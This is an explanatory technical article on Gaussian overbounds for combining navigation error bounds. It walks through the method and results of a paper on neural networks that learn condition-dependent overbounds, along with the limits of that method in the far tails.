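Navigation engineers use whole distributions because adding the quantiles of separate errors doesn't give the quantile of the total error. Suppose that low voltage raises a winding's temperature by 10 °C in 4% of hours and has no effect otherwise, and that a clogged filter independently does the same. The 95% quantile of each effect is zero, so the two quantiles add up to zero. But the total effect exceeds zero in 7.8% of hours, more than the 5% that a 95% quantile allows.

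More often, adding quantiles gives a bound that is much too wide. For ten independent normal errors of equal size, the individual 99.9% bounds add up to 30.9 standard deviations of a single error, while the 99.9% bound on the sum of the errors is 9.8. Guaranteeing the total without assuming how the errors are related requires dividing the permitted miss rate among them, which raises the sum of the bounds to 37.2.

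Overbounds can be added if the errors are independent and the inequality holds at every level. Each error can then be paired with the value of the same rank in its overbound, which is never smaller, so the sum of the overbounds is never below the sum of the errors. The sum of independent normal variables is also normal, with the means and the variances added. Independence is essential because if the ten errors always rose together, their true 99.9% bound would be 30.9, not 9.8.

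Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*, train a network to output an overbound that depends on the conditions, such as the elevation of a satellite. Apart from a small allowance for finite samples, the method for the upper tail works as follows:

1. The network estimates 100 quantiles. The estimate at level τ is m_τ + S Φ⁻¹(τ), with a separate m_τ for each level but one S for all of them. Φ⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution.
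2. The training loss is a sum of pinball losses, with weights 1/(4τ(1 − τ)) that give the tails more influence. At the 99% level the weight is 25 times that at the median.
3. The overbound uses the largest m_τ as its mean, M. Since M is at least as large as every m_τ, the overbound lies at or above all 100 estimated quantiles.
4. A penalty on the distance between the overbound and the estimated quantiles keeps it from becoming needlessly wide.
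5. The penalty can pull the estimates inwards, so training aims at slightly more extreme quantiles to compensate.
6. Liu and colleagues train five networks from different random starts and keep the most cautious bound on each side.

The compensation in step 5 is small, but the bound's safety depends on it. In one test, it shifted the target levels by 0.2% of the tail probability, which raised the upper protection level from 15.7, below the true value of 16.0, to 17.5. A quarter of that shift was not enough to make the bound safe. Liu and colleagues derived a sufficient size for the shift from an analysis of the training loss, but a bound this sensitive to a small shift needs checking on new data.

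At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the learned protection ranges were narrower than those from two older methods, which fit one overbound to a whole error distribution. On three simulated distributions, they were 7–22% narrower. For errors from the lower atmosphere, they were 3–6% narrower, depending on the version. They were more than 80% narrower for errors from signals reflected in city streets and more than 90% narrower for errors from the ionosphere.

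The largest gains come mostly from using more information. For reflected signals and the ionosphere, the older methods used no inputs, so the same curve had to cover good and bad conditions. A fairer comparison for the ionosphere is the existing aviation method, which sorts two of the same inputs into 40 bins. The learned ranges were about 70% narrower than that method's. All the main learned bounds were conservative on the errors Liu and colleagues examined, including more than 3 million ionosphere samples.

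The protection levels are for a risk of 0.1%, but the guarantee doesn't reach that far into the tails. The 100 quantile levels are evenly spaced, so the outermost ones leave about 1% in each tail. Liu and colleagues prove that the bound also holds between quantile levels if the true quantiles change slowly enough and the bound has enough margin, but their proof doesn't cover the tails beyond the outermost levels. The bound also relies on the network's estimates of the true quantiles, so errors in those estimates can make it unsafe.

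A normal overbound that holds up to the last level can fail beyond it, as the t-distribution shows. A normal curve with 12% more spread matches the t-distribution's 99% quantile and lies above all its quantiles between 50% and 99%. But the curve's 99.9% point is 3.46 standard deviations above the mean, and outcomes from the t-distribution exceed that point 3.3 times in 1,000 instead of once in 1,000. In the winding's middle state, a normal overbound for such noise would need a standard deviation of 6.0 °C instead of 5 °C to be safe at a limit three standard deviations away, and 7.8 °C at a limit five away. No normal curve is wide enough at every distance, because the t-distribution's tail eventually rises above that of any normal curve.
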